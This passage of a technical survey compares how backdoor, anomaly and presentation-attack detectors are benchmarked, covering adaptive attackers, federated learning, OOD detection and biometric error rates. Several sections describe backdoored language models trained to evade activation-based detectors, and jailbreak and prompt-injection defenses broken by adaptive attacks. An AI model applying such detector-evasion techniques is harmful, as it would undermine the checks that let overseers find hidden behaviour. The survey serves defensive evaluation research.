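The testers then looked for what the misjudged models had in common. Many had undergone stronger adversarial training, which makes a model resist small malicious changes to its inputs. In one round, half of the misjudged models had been trained on the same dataset of grocery reviews, one of 11 datasets in use. The testers could not tell whether that data had produced real shortcuts in the models or whether the detectors worked poorly on models trained on it.

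Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2022) met the same problem on TrojAI models in *An Adaptive Black-box Backdoor Detection Method for Deep Neural Networks*. Their detector pastes coloured squares onto pictures and flags a model if its answers shift towards one class. Trying more colours caught more backdoors but also gave clean models more chances to react, and beyond four rounds of colours the added false alarms outweighed the gains. On TrojAI's 288 held-out models, half of them clean, most of the errors were false positives on clean models that responded almost exactly as backdoored ones did.

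Some evidence suggests that natural trojans are weaker than planted ones. In a later round on traffic signs, the TrojAI testers searched clean and backdoored models for small patches that changed the model's answer. Excluding patches that had rediscovered a planted trigger, the two groups were about equally vulnerable. None of the remaining patches that resembled the planted triggers in size and position worked more than 80% of the time, while the planted triggers almost always worked. Reese and colleagues conclude that natural vulnerabilities did not appear to distort the programme's metrics. However, only one of the 108 clean models in that round had fooled half of the teams, so the experiment is weak evidence about rounds where at least 10% of clean models had. In their closing chapter, they still describe false positives as "a persistent challenge".

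Whether these cases are errors depends on the user. An investigator who wants to know if a supplier sabotaged a model needs a detector that ignores natural trojans. A company deciding whether to deploy the model may want to know about any pattern that reliably fools it, planted or not. For that company, a benchmark that counts warnings about natural trojans as false positives overstates the FPR.

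## How far do scores fall when the attacker knows the defense?

Most of the scores discussed so far come from attacks that researchers designed before they saw the defense. An adaptive attacker studies the defense first and designs an attack to beat it. A fixed attack suite can't include that attack, because nobody can design it until the defense exists. An adaptive attacker may therefore do much better against the defense than the attacks in the suite did.

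### The defender moves first

The situation is a game in which the defender moves first. The defender commits to a defense d, and the attacker then looks for the attack a that works best against it. The lowest ASR that the defender can guarantee is:

min over defenses d of [max over attacks a of ASR(a, d)]

A benchmark reverses the order of play. The attacks come first, and researchers can adjust a defense until it stops them. For any defense and any suite:

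average ASR over the suite ≤ highest ASR in the suite ≤ highest ASR over all attacks

An adaptive attacker can do at least as well as the average attack in the test suite, and may do better. Testers can narrow the gap between the two by adding attacks, but they can't determine from the suite alone how much of it remains.

Which side moves first depends on what each side knows about the other, not on who acts earlier. An attacker uploads a backdoored model before the buyer scans it, but if the scanner is public, the attacker may already have tested the model against it.

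Federated learning offers a small example with real numbers. Many clients, such as phones or hospitals, train a shared model on their own data and send only their updates to a central server, which combines them. An attacker who controls a few clients can plant a backdoor through their updates, and the server can defend itself by changing how it combines updates. Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *BackFed*, tested many such defenses, including two called Krum and trimmed mean. On CIFAR-10, they used the same kind of trigger but delivered the backdoor in two ways:

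| Defense | ASR, first delivery | ASR, second delivery | Average | ASR if the attacker knows the defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 5% | 76% | 40% | 76% |
| Trimmed mean | 83% | 1% | 42% | 83% |

The averages are nearly equal, and both are about half the ASR an informed attacker would achieve. If the server instead picked one of the two defenses at random, choosing Krum 54% of the time, and kept its choice secret, the attacker's expected ASR would be 41% with either delivery. This protection would last only until someone leaked or guessed the choice.

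Cryptographers avoid relying on the secrecy of a defense. Fenaux, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Hammer and Anvil*, apply the same principle to federated learning. Their attacker knows the server's method, its settings and every honest client's update. They reason that a defense which withstands this attacker will also withstand a less informed one. But a defense that fails against this attacker might still stop most real ones.

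### How many papers test it

Abad and colleagues surveyed 183 defenses and found some consideration of an adaptive attacker for about 58% of them. The share was about 55% at AI conferences and 67% at security conferences. The five most popular attacks in these papers all date from 2021 or earlier, so many of the newer defenses have mainly been tested against attacks that predate them.

Even 58% may be too high, because a paper can count as having considered an adaptive attacker no matter how weak its attack was. Abad and colleagues write in their introduction that researchers almost never test defenses against attackers who know how the defense works. That is hard to reconcile with 58% unless they consider most of the tests inadequate. They recommend an adaptive test in every evaluation, but their own 3,000 experiments used five fixed attacks.

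### Federated learning

Fenaux and colleagues designed adaptive attacks against 13 defenses and ran seven of the attacks on CIFAR-10, with 20 clients. They expected the other six defenses to fail in similar ways. The table shows how many malicious clients they needed to break each defense, and what happened when they controlled eight clients.

| Defense | Malicious clients needed | ASR with that number | ASR with eight |
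|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 99.6% | 100.0% |
| Clipped super-fine-tuning | 1 | 87.5% | 98.7% |
| Norm-bounding | 1 | 90.5% | 100.0% |
| Krum | 1 | 97.3% | 100.0% |
| Median-of-means | 2 | 99.8% | 100.0% |
| Repeated median-of-means | 2 | 99.8% | 100.0% |
| FLAME | 2 | 55.6% | 98.3% |
| Multi-Metrics | 4 | 98.9% | 99.3% |

With eight malicious clients, the defenses made almost no difference. But these results don't show how far the attack success rate (ASR) rose, because the paper gives no matching rate for ordinary attacks against most of the seven defenses.

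It does have such figures for three new defenses, each of which combines an existing method of screening updates with clipped super-fine-tuning, a way of retraining the model on a little clean data. Fenaux and colleagues tested all three against four existing attacks and against their own adaptive ones, with eight malicious clients:

| Screening method in the combination | Average ASR, four existing attacks | ASR, adaptive attack |
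|---|---|---|
| Multi-Metrics | 3.4% | 35.5% |
| FLAME | 3.6% | 13.7% |
| Krum | 8.3% | 26.9% |

Against an adaptive attacker, the attack success rate (ASR) rose to between three and eleven times its previous level, and the combination with the best average against existing attacks became the worst of the three. Someone choosing between Multi-Metrics and FLAME based on the existing attacks would have seen a 0.2-point difference and missed a 22-point difference in the other direction against the adaptive attacker.

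Fenaux and colleagues call all three combinations "undefeated", apparently because they count a defense as broken only when the ASR reaches 50%. By that standard, a defense can be undefeated while an attacker succeeds more than one time in three. The low figures also depend on their theoretical argument that the best attack on the screening method is also the best attack on the combination, so a better attack than theirs could raise all three figures. Three other combinations failed outright, with ASRs of 68% to 94%.

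The attackers in *BackFed* do not know how the server combines updates, so Dao and colleagues' results show the effect of stronger attacks rather than adaptive ones. Against IBA, an attack that optimises its trigger instead of using a fixed pattern, 12 of 13 defenses on CIFAR-10 had an ASR of 100%, and the other had 61%. Part of this success has little to do with backdoors, because IBA's triggers could fool the model up to 60% of the time before any poisoning began. Still, Krum's ASR of 5% against the fixed trigger would have badly misled a server operator who had seen only that score.

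### Image classifiers and language models

*Backdoor Secrets Unveiled* (Pal, Yao and colleagues, 2024) compared five methods of finding poisoned images in a training set. STRIP, the blending detector, had an average AUROC of 0.95 over seven ordinary attacks on CIFAR-10. Its AUROC was 0.14 on Adaptive-Blend, an attack that other researchers had designed against a different family of detectors. An AUROC that far below 0.5 means that STRIP usually scored clean images as more suspicious than poisoned ones. Its average over all eight attacks was still 0.85.

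The attack's design may not explain the whole fall. Adaptive-Blend poisoned 0.3% of the images, while the other attacks poisoned 10%, and defenses generally do worse when less of the data is poisoned. Three of the other methods also scored below 0.5 on Adaptive-Blend, while Pal and colleagues' own method scored 0.90.

For language models, Keenan and colleagues compared their detector with four that look for unusual patterns in a model's internal activations. They tested all five on a model with an ordinary backdoor and on one they had trained to hide the same kind of backdoor from such detectors.

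| Detector | AUROC, ordinary backdoor | AUROC, model trained to evade detection |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 0.943 | 0.660 |
| Mahalanobis++ | 0.953 | 0.853 |
| TED | 0.972 | 0.910 |
| VAE | 0.956 | 0.365 |
| Keenan and colleagues' method | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The comparison is slightly uneven because the two models were also trained on different amounts of data. But the falls are large, and AUROC understates some of them. If clean and attack scores are normally distributed with equal spread, the Mahalanobis detector's TPR at an FPR of 1% drops from 46% to 4%.

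According to the paper's appendix, the training targeted only the standard Mahalanobis detector. The next three rows therefore show how well this attack transfers to other detectors, and training against TED might well have pushed its AUROC below 0.910. The perfect score in the last row has the same limitation. It shows that an attack on activation-based detectors does not transfer to a detector that works differently, but nobody had trained a model to evade the new method.

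The appendix doesn't test an attacker who knows the defense. In the closest experiment, on an image classifier, Keenan and colleagues mixed triggered pictures into the trusted set, which the detector uses as its reference for normal behaviour. When 5% of the set carried the attack's trigger, AUROC fell from 0.997 to 0.878 for the CLC variant and from 0.968 to 0.908 for CCCC. This measures the effect of a flaw in the defender's data, which an attacker might or might not be able to cause.

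Keenan and colleagues have a theoretical reason to expect some resistance. A backdoor that leaves ordinary performance intact should depend mostly on parts of the model that ordinary inputs hardly use, and their detector is sensitive to that difference. They derived a quantity that must exceed 1 for detection to succeed and measured it at 1.15 in a toy model with about 12,500 parameters. The margin is narrow, and they acknowledge that larger models may behave differently.

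### The same pattern in neighbouring fields

Researchers on adversarial examples had this problem earlier. In 2018, Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner retested nine defenses from one conference, breaking six completely and one partly. Adaptive tests then became more common, but they were often too weak. In 2020, Florian Tramèr and three colleagues broke all 13 defenses they examined, although the original papers had attempted adaptive tests.

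Also in 2020, Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein released AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that adapt to each model without hand tuning. They ran it on more than 50 published models. In all but one case, the model's accuracy under attack was lower than its developers had reported, often by more than ten percentage points. The RobustBench leaderboard made AutoAttack its standard test, so every model listed there faces the same attacks.

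Privacy defenses against membership inference have a similar history. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (2024) re-tested five defenses without formal guarantees. None of them effectively protected the most vulnerable records against attacks adapted to the defense, and earlier tests had understated the leakage by about a factor of ten. Part of that error came from averaging leakage over all records, but more of it came from using weak attacks.

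The largest recent re-evaluation, *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), tested 12 well-known defenses of language models against jailbreaks and prompt injections. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse, and a prompt injection is a malicious instruction hidden in material that the model processes. Most of the defenses' original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. The new attacks, some by human experts and some automated, succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defenses.

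Many of the original tests reused fixed collections of known jailbreak prompts. Those prompts had worked on some earlier model, so blocking them shows only that old attacks no longer work. *The Attacker Moves Second* calls current practice "strictly worse" than that of adversarial-example research a decade ago.

These figures show that a defense with a near-zero ASR on a fixed suite can have an ASR above 90% against someone who has studied it. They don't establish what share of all defenses would fail, because researchers chose which ones to re-test and may prefer targets they expect to break.

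### Why a failed attack proves little

A successful adaptive attack shows that an attacker who knows the defense can break it, but a failed one can mean either that the defense is strong or that the attack was poor. The people who run the test often built the defense themselves.

Pal and colleagues designed an attack against their own detector. It worked on the model they optimised it for, but when they used it to poison a new model's training data, the detector still had an AUROC of 0.955. They concluded that the attack had not reduced the detector's effectiveness. One explanation they offer is that the attack doesn't carry over from one training run to another, which would be a weakness of the attack rather than a strength of the defense.

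The paper's other results support that reading. An adaptive attacker can always use an existing attack, so the best adaptive attack must do at least as well as the best attack in the suite. The method's AUROC was only 0.575 against DFST, an attack that predates the method, so the purpose-built attack was much weaker than one already available. The reported standard deviation of 0.333 is also wrong. Three AUROCs that average 0.955 cannot have a standard deviation above about 0.08, because none can exceed 1.

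The same check applies to other papers. If a defense does better in its adaptive test than against some attack in the fixed suite, the adaptive test does not show the defense's worst case.

Another obstacle is the work that adaptive attacks require. The code for a fixed attack can be reused against every later defense, whereas an adaptive attack may be a research project for each one. Slow defenses are especially hard to test. Keenan and colleagues' detector takes about 12 seconds per prompt on a small language model, compared with about 0.1 seconds for the activation-based detectors, so each trial of an attack against it takes around 120 times as long. A defense can stay unbroken for years because few people have the resources to attack it.

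An adaptive attack doesn't stay adaptive once a leaderboard adds it to a fixed test suite, because developers can then design the next defense to stop it. If testers instead design a new attack for each defense, the scores are no longer comparable, since a lower attack success rate (ASR) may only mean that a less skilled tester tested that defense.

The best argument for keeping fixed suites is that they take little effort to run, are repeatable, and give every defense the same test. They can also rule defenses out, since one that fails against a known attack doesn't need an adaptive test. Some attackers just run published code, and a fixed suite is a fair model of that threat. It is a poor basis only for claiming that a defense will withstand an attacker who knows about it.

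### Outside testers, budgets and proofs

Outside testers have more reason to break a defense than its developers do, and a leaderboard can make use of their attacks. RobustBench starts with an AutoAttack score for each model and can replace it with a lower one if somebody finds a stronger attack. The score then reflects the best attack so far, and it becomes more informative as more people attack the model. This suits adversarial examples because a short rule defines what the attacker may do, such as changing each pixel by no more than a set amount. Backdoor attackers may control the data, the training or the finished model, so a leaderboard would need separate rankings for each.

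A tester can also state the attack budget: what the attackers knew, how many attempts they made, and how much time and computing they used. A report of no successful attacks means little without this information. Suppose ten independent teams try to break a defense and all fail. With 95% confidence, the chance that another similar team would succeed is at most 26%. After 100 failures, the limit is 3%. But if 100 more independent teams each had a 3% chance, at least one would succeed about 95% of the time, and others could use the attack if that team published it. The calculation also assumes that real attackers are no better than the testers.

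Reporting the attack success rate at several attacker budgets would be more informative than a single verdict, because it would distinguish a defense that holds for an hour but fails after a week from one that fails at once. Biometric testers already take an attacker's effort into account. *The Attacker Moves Second* argues that testing language models requires human testers as well as automated attacks, so the budget also includes hours of skilled work.

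A certified bound avoids the dependence on testers' skill, because it is a mathematical proof that covers every attack of a given kind. Differential privacy is the best-known example. It limits how much any one record can affect the outcome of training, usually by adding noise. As the *Technical Report for the Forgotten-by-Design Project* (2025) explains, this bounds the ratio of TPR to FPR for any membership inference attack, on any dataset and for any record. Apart from a small extra term in many versions, the bound is:

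TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR

A larger ε means a weaker guarantee. With ε = 1, an attacker who accepts an FPR of 0.1% can have a TPR of at most 0.27%. With ε = 7, the limit is 110%, which rules out nothing. Strong guarantees usually reduce accuracy, so developers often settle for weak ones. A method with a weak guarantee can still be a good defense. In *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, a carefully tuned version of differentially private training with a weak guarantee protected records better than all five rival defenses at similar accuracy.

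A proof helps only if it bounds the quantity that matters. Median-of-means, one of the defenses that Fenaux and colleagues broke, has a proven limit on how much malicious updates can affect the combined model. The proof is valid, but the attack success rate (ASR) still reached 99.8% with two malicious clients out of 20, because limiting their influence on the model doesn't limit attack success. Proofs about detection are also limited in scope. ARC showed that, under certain cryptographic assumptions, some backdoors escape every efficient defender, so no practical detector can be certified against all backdoors. A certificate can cover only specified attacks, such as those that poison at most a given number of training examples, and it gives no guarantee against an attacker who can poison more.

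## Do general anomaly detection benchmarks have the same faults?

Most anomaly detectors look for things that nobody designed to evade detection, such as failing pumps, rare diseases or photographs unlike any in a model's training data. Researchers compare these detectors much as they compare backdoor defenses, by averaging a score over many datasets. These benchmarks share some faults with backdoor benchmarks, but one of the main objections to averaging does not apply because there is no attacker.

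### Average ranks over many tables

*ADBench* (Han, Hu et al., 2022) tested 30 detectors on 57 tabular datasets. Each row is a case, such as a patient or a network connection, and a minority of the rows are anomalies. Fourteen of the detectors were unsupervised, meaning they were given no labels showing which rows were anomalous. *ADBench* summarised each detector by its mean AUROC and average rank, and found that no unsupervised detector was significantly better than the others.

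But on single datasets, the differences were very large. The table shows the AUROC of three unsupervised detectors, with their rank among the 14 in brackets. KNN scores a row by its distance to nearby rows, CBLOF by its distance from large clusters, and isolation forest by how easily random cuts separate it from the rest.

| Dataset | CBLOF | KNN | Isolation forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| musk | 1.00 (1st) | 0.70 (11th) | 1.00 (4th) |
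| wine | 0.26 (14th) | 0.45 (11th) | 0.80 (5th) |
| vowels | 0.90 (5th) | 0.97 (1st) | 0.74 (6th) |
| http | 1.00 (3rd) | 0.03 (13th) | 1.00 (1st) |
| Average rank, all 57 datasets | 5.2 | 6.0 | 5.2 |

On the http dataset, KNN nearly always rated an anomaly as less suspicious than a normal row. The anomalies are probably very similar to one another, so each has close neighbours and gets a low anomaly score. A user could not detect this failure from an average rank of 6.0.

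An average rank shows how a detector usually places against a particular set of other detectors, not how well it works. COF came first on a speech dataset with an AUROC of 0.56, barely better than guessing, while KNN came 11th on a dataset of breast tumours with 0.92. Equal average ranks can also hide different strengths. CBLOF and isolation forest both have an average rank of 5.2, but CBLOF did better on 33 datasets and isolation forest on 24.

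Much of the variation comes from the kind of anomaly. Han and colleagues generated several kinds and found that KNN was best at detecting global anomalies, which are far from all normal data. LOF, another detector, was best at local anomalies, which are unusual only compared with their neighbours. But it did poorly on anomalies that form clusters. A detector's average therefore depends on the mix of anomalies in the benchmark, just as the average for the TrojAI probes depended on the mix of easy and hard trojans.

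*MacrOData* (Ding, Klüttermann and colleagues, 2026) argues that ADBench has a narrow mix of anomaly types. In 2024, a detector based on diffusion models beat 23 others on ADBench, and plain KNN came second. *MacrOData* shows that one version of the winner gives rows the same ranking as their average squared distance to their nearest neighbours, so it is almost the same method as KNN. The paper concludes that ADBench mostly contains global anomalies. This evidence is indirect, because the paper infers the kind of anomaly from which methods succeed. Its other complaints are easier to check. Some datasets are near-duplicates, so the average counts similar data twice. The wine dataset has only ten anomalies, so CBLOF's score of 0.26 on it may be partly bad luck.

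MacrOData, their replacement, has 2,446 datasets and compares 14 detectors with five relative measures instead of a mean score. In the main comparison, based on AUPRC, a pretrained model called OutFormer had the best average rank, 4.84, but its rank had a standard deviation of 3.8 places. KNN came seventh. OutFormer also had the best win rate, but it came third by Elo rating, where another pretrained model led. Using thousands of datasets makes the average more precise, but it doesn't make a detector's results more consistent or show which summary measure to use.

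ADBench remains in use. *Adapting prior-data fitted networks for tabular anomaly detection* (2026) summarises each method by its mean AUROC and mean rank on 47 of the datasets. *Witnesses Explain Anomalies* (2026) does the same for 17 methods and also counts the datasets on which each method came first. The method with the best mean rank, 5.64, came first on only about seven of the 47. KDE had a mean rank of 8.69, close to the 9 expected from random ranking, but it came first on six datasets, more than the method with the second-best mean rank. KDE would be a good choice for a user whose data resembled those six, but the user would need the results for each dataset to see this.

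Giving detectors some labels doesn't remove the problem. *Rethinking Weak Supervision in Anomaly Detection* (2026) tested models with one labelled anomaly per dataset. The model TabPFN ranked first of 18 on one dataset, with an AUROC of 0.95, and last on another, with 0.53.

### Point adjustment

A time series is a sequence of measurements, such as a pump's temperature every minute, and an anomaly in it often lasts for a while. Many researchers score detectors with a rule called point adjustment. If a detector flags any moment in an anomalous stretch, the rule credits it with the whole stretch. *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Time-series* (2022) gives the reasoning, which is that a single alert may be enough for someone to react in time. Researchers then calculate the F1 score, which combines precision and recall:

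F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a pump runs for 1,000 minutes and malfunctions for 100 consecutive minutes. A useless detector raises alarms at 20 random minutes. On average, two alarms fall within the malfunction and 18 outside it.

| | Without adjustment | With adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Anomalous minutes credited | 2 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| False alarms | 18 | 18 |
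| Precision | 10% | 85% |
| Recall | 2% | 100% |
| F1 | 0.03 | 0.92 |

There is an 88% chance that at least one of the detector's 20 random alarms will hit the malfunction. The rule counts that one hit as 100 correct minutes but each false alarm as only one wrong minute. It inflates the score more when anomalies last longer. If the pump had ten separate malfunctions of 10 minutes each, the random alarms would hit fewer than one in five of them, and the adjusted F1 would be about 0.27.

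*Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-series Anomaly Detection* (2021) compared random anomaly scores with leading methods on real benchmarks. According to *Self-Supervised Time-Series Anomaly Detection Using Learnable Data Augmentation* (2024), the random scores had a higher point-adjusted F1 than the leading methods on most of the datasets, but the worst F1 without adjustment. Point adjustment also ignores delay. *Formally Exploring Time-Series Anomaly Detection Evaluation Metrics* (2025) gives examples in which an alarm at the start of an anomaly gets the same recall as a later one.

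The rule is still reasonable in principle, because an operator may need only one warning. *Navigating the Metric Maze* (2023) recommends the composite F-score for such cases. This score measures recall over whole anomalies but precision over individual moments, so the random alarms in the example would have a recall of 100%, a precision of 10% and a score of 0.18. Another option, PA%K, gives credit for an entire anomalous stretch only if the detector flagged more than a chosen percentage of it.

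### Flawed data and a better measure

In *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed*, Wu and Keogh argued that most of the series in several popular collections had at least one of four flaws. Some anomalies were trivial to find, some series had unrealistically many anomalies, some labels were wrong, and in some datasets the anomalies tended to come at the end of the series. A detector that always flagged the last few points would do well on those datasets.

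In *The Elephant in the Room* (2024), Liu and Paparrizos introduced TSB-AD, a benchmark of 1,070 checked series from 40 datasets. Unlike Wu and Keogh, they thought trivial anomalies were worth keeping, because sophisticated detectors sometimes miss them. They also took only a sample from each of the largest datasets, so that a method could not win by doing well on just one. However, when they split recordings from several sensors into single series, they kept those on which the best available detectors scored highest, which probably favours anomalies that existing methods can find.

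Liu and Paparrizos compared ten measures and recommended VUS-PR, the area under the precision-recall curve averaged over tolerance zones of different widths around each anomaly. Because of these zones, an alarm that comes slightly early or late still gets some credit. In one artificial example, random scores got an adjusted F1 of 0.73 but a VUS-PR of 0.09.

VUS-PR has since held up well. *Did We Actually Fix It?* (Lyu, 2026) tested whether random detectors could score well on the measures proposed to replace point adjustment. It was hard to score well on any of them with a single random attempt. But researchers often try many settings and report the best, so Lyu also took the best of several random attempts. With three attempts, random scores came close to the best real detector on a quarter of the series under the affiliation-F1 measure. The same happened under AUROC and similar measures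 after about ten attempts, while VUS-PR scores barely changed on nearly all the datasets.

*Toward a Scalable and Adaptive Evaluation Measure for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) raises two other objections to VUS measures. The measures took more than seven and a half hours to calculate for 32 detectors on TSB-AD's 870 single-sensor series, and they apply the same tolerances to a momentary spike as to a long fault.

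Researchers now usually report VUS-PR as an average over TSB-AD. *Matrix Profile for Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) gives the mean over all series and the average rank over datasets. According to *LEAP* (2026), the best published mean on series from several sensors was 0.48, so the benchmark is far from solved.

The average hides strengths here as well. In Liu and Paparrizos's results for single sensors, the forecasting model TimesFM was the best detector of anomalies lasting a single moment, but it did not make the overall top 12. Such models predict one value at a time from a short history, and they detect long anomalies poorly. Anyone using the main leaderboard to choose a detector for brief spikes would have overlooked TimesFM.

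VUS-PR also averages over thresholds. Liu and Paparrizos treat choosing a threshold as a separate problem, and for measures that need one, they use the threshold that works best on the test data. Finding it requires labels that an operator would not have, as does finding the best-DER threshold in backdoor tests.

### Unfamiliar images and a single threshold

An image classifier trained on animals and vehicles will assign even an X-ray to one of its classes. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detectors are designed to flag such inputs. *OpenOOD* (2022) tests them by treating one dataset as ordinary and several others as anomalous. "Near" test sets contain different classes in a similar style, while "far" sets also look different. When CIFAR-10 is the ordinary dataset, the near sets are CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, and the far sets include SVHN, a collection of house numbers.

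OpenOOD averages the near and far results separately, so an easy far set can't make up for failures on the near ones. Each average can still hide differences within its group, and the standard tests also leave out some difficult ordinary inputs. For example, even if a classifier recognises the dog in a sketch, a detector may flag the sketch as unfamiliar. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023) added a "full-spectrum" test that includes familiar objects in unfamiliar styles, so these false alarms count.

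A deployed detector has to use one threshold for every kind of anomaly. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, point out that benchmarks often use a new threshold for each test set. They ran two detectors, ODIN and SNGP, on classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, and set a single threshold for each detector that gave a 5% false positive rate on ordinary images.

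| Detector | Result | Tiny ImageNet | LSUN | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ODIN | AUROC | 0.991 | 0.979 | 0.899 |
| | Anomalies missed | 4.3% | 11.4% | 50.9% |
| SNGP | AUROC | 0.974 | 0.991 | 0.991 |
| | Anomalies missed | 14.1% | 5.0% | 5.0% |

ODIN has an average AUROC of 0.956, but it missed half of the house-number images. It also did worst on the set that OpenOOD classes as far and best on one that OpenOOD classes as near. These labels describe how the images differ, which doesn't always match how hard they are for a given detector to catch.

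FPR@95 can hide the problem by giving each test set its own threshold. To catch 95% of the Tiny ImageNet pictures, ODIN needs an FPR of no more than 5%. To catch 95% of the house numbers, it needs an FPR above 20%, because it still missed 17% of them at an FPR of 19.6%. An average of the two FPRs would not describe any detector someone could run.

This applies when anomalies are the positive class. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues found that some papers, including the first OpenOOD paper, instead treat ordinary images as positive. "FPR@95" then means the share of anomalies missed when the detector accepts 95% of ordinary images, so two papers can report different quantities under the same name. Treating ordinary images as positive is more useful to an operator because the threshold stays the same for every test set.

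Humblot-Renaux and colleagues proposed a new measure, the area under the threshold curve (AUTC), which rewards detectors for keeping the two groups of scores far apart. With scores between 0 and 1, it averages the FPR and the miss rate over all thresholds. The calculation simplifies to:

AUTC = (1 + average ordinary score − average anomaly score) / 2

A lower AUTC is better. If every ordinary image scores 0.4 and every anomaly 0.6, the AUTC is 0.4. Stretching the scores to 0 and 1 lowers it to 0, although the detector can make the same decisions. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues acknowledge that rescaling affects the result. AUTC also depends only on the average score of each group, whereas the FPR at a strict threshold depends on the highest scores among ordinary images. On Tiny ImageNet, SNGP had a better AUTC than ODIN (0.26 against 0.34) but missed more than three times as many anomalies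 at an FPR of 5%.

Some researchers have adopted AUTC, for example in *Out of Distribution Detection for Efficient Continual Learning in Quality Prediction* (2025), a study of arc welding. But its inventors also address the threshold problem more directly, by advising researchers to set one threshold without using the test anomalies, keep it for every test set, and report the errors on each.

### When nobody chooses the anomaly

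Thresholds chosen after the fact and averages over dissimilar cases cause problems in both backdoor and general anomaly detection benchmarks. Other faults have little to do with backdoors. Point adjustment is a problem in time-series benchmarks, and doubtful labels are also more common there than in backdoor tests, where researchers plant the triggers themselves.

The biggest difference between the fields is the attacker. A bearing doesn't wear out differently because a factory installed a new detector, so past fault frequencies are a reasonable guide to future ones. A frequency-weighted average therefore suits faults like these, although it fails against an attacker who picks whatever a defense misses.

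Suppose a factory expects 90 worn bearings and 10 leaking seals a year, and has to choose between two detectors with the same FPR:

| Detector | Worn bearings caught | Leaking seals caught | Unweighted average | Faults missed per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 20% | 57.5% | 12.5 |
| B | 80% | 80% | 80% | 20 |

Detector B scores better on the unweighted average and on the worst case, but A misses fewer faults. If all faults do equal damage, the factory should choose A. If a missed leak does ten times as much damage as a missed bearing fault, the total harm is 84.5 units with A and 38 with B, so the factory should choose B. In both cases, the right measure is an average weighted by how often each fault occurs and how much damage it does when missed.

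The averages in ADBench and TSB-AD are not weighted by how common each kind of data is in practice. ADBench gives every dataset equal weight, but a factory runs its detector on its own data every day. A good average is therefore useful mainly to someone who knows little about their data and wants a sensible first choice. Liu, Lee and Paparrizos note in *TSB-AutoAD* that a time-series detector that works well on one dataset may fail on another. Even a little knowledge of the data can help more than choosing a detector that ranks high overall. Han and colleagues found in ADBench that most methods designed to use a few labels beat the best unsupervised detector once 1% of the anomalies in the training data were labeled.

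Some anomalies are deliberate. ADBench includes datasets on fraud and network attacks as well as disease and industrial faults. A fraudster who learns what a detector misses can do more of it, so past frequencies are a poor guide to future ones, and the worst case matters as it does for backdoors. A mean over all the datasets mixes deliberate anomalies with the rest. Ding and colleagues label their real datasets by subject, so a user can average over equipment failures without including fraud.

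## How does biometrics report detectors that face attackers?

A presentation attack uses a printed photo, a mask or a recorded voice to fool a biometric system, and many systems include a detector to stop such attacks. Detecting them resembles flagging triggered inputs, because an adversary can choose among many kinds of attack and every false alarm turns away a legitimate user. Biometric researchers long summarised the performance of these detectors by averaging two error rates, much as backdoor researchers do with DER. The biometric testing standard now favours separate rates for each kind of attack.

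### One error rate for each kind of attack

The biometrics standard for reporting attack detection is ISO/IEC 30107-3. The current edition, ISO/IEC's *Biometric presentation attack detection* (2023), compares two hypothetical systems that each face ten kinds of attack. The first detects 90% of attacks overall, catching every attack of nine kinds and none of the tenth. The second detects 85% of each kind. ISO/IEC judge the first system worse for security, unless something else keeps attackers from using the tenth kind.

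The standard calls a kind of attack a "species". All the fake fingerprints that someone makes by one method from one material belong to the same species, even if they copy different people's fingers. Testers calculate two main error rates:

- **Attack presentation classification error rate (APCER):** the share of attacks of one species that the detector accepts as genuine. This is 1 − TPR for that species.
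- **Bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER):** the share of genuine presentations that the detector flags as attacks. This is the FPR.

The standard summarises several species by taking the APCER of the most successful one within a given "attack potential", a grade of the attacker's ability. The result is the worst case only among attacks that an attacker of that ability could carry out.

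ISO/IEC also explain that an average over species means little because nobody can assemble a representative set. A fake fingerprint's material, thickness, moisture and temperature all affect the detector, so a tester could easily define tens of thousands of species. Testing them properly would take hundreds of thousands of presentations, and the error rates still would not carry over to a new material.

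### The averaged rate

According to *A Survey On Anti-Spoofing Methods For Face Recognition with RGB Cameras* (2020), researchers proposed the half total error rate in 2011. It is the average of the share of attacks accepted and the share of genuine users rejected. After ISO/IEC published the first edition of the standard in 2017, most researchers adopted its terms and reported the average classification error rate (ACER):

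ACER = (APCER + BPCER) / 2

ACER, which equals 1 minus balanced accuracy, is nearly the same measure as DER applied to a detector. If the undefended model is accurate and the attack always works, DER is approximately 1 − ACER.

Suppose a tester tries 500 printed photos, 450 photos on screens and 50 silicone masks, which cost more to make. The detector stops every photo but accepts every mask, and it flags 1% of genuine users. The APCER over all 1,000 attacks is 5%, so the ACER is 3%. If the tester instead uses the APCER of the worst species, which is 100%, the ACER is 50.5%, slightly worse than the 50% that a system accepting everybody would score.

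Researchers have called both versions ACER. *Partial Attack Supervision and Regional Weighted Inference* (2021) calculates it over all the test data, while *Deep Pixel-wise Binary Supervision for Face Presentation Attack Detection* (2019) uses the worst attack type. A reader who sees an ACER of 3% has to find out which version it is before drawing any conclusion about masks.

*Diff-IrisPAD* (2026) notes that the 2017 edition deprecated ACER, and the 2023 edition does not define it. Researchers still report ACER to compare their results with older ones. Igene, Hossain and colleagues (2024), in *Face Liveness Detection Competition (LivDet-Face)*, acknowledge the deprecation but ranked contestants by ACER, using an APCER averaged over all attack images. The table shows three of the nine entries for still images, and an extra column gives ACER recalculated from the worst attack type.

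| Entry | Attacks accepted, average | Attacks accepted, worst type | Genuine images rejected | ACER | ACER from worst type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous (winner) | 8.5% | 35.1% | 1.3% | 4.9% | 18.2% |
| IDLiveFace | 0.5% | 2.4% | 10.6% | 5.5% | 6.5% |
| WVU-V2 | 0.9% | 14.4% | 18.9% | 9.9% | 16.7% |

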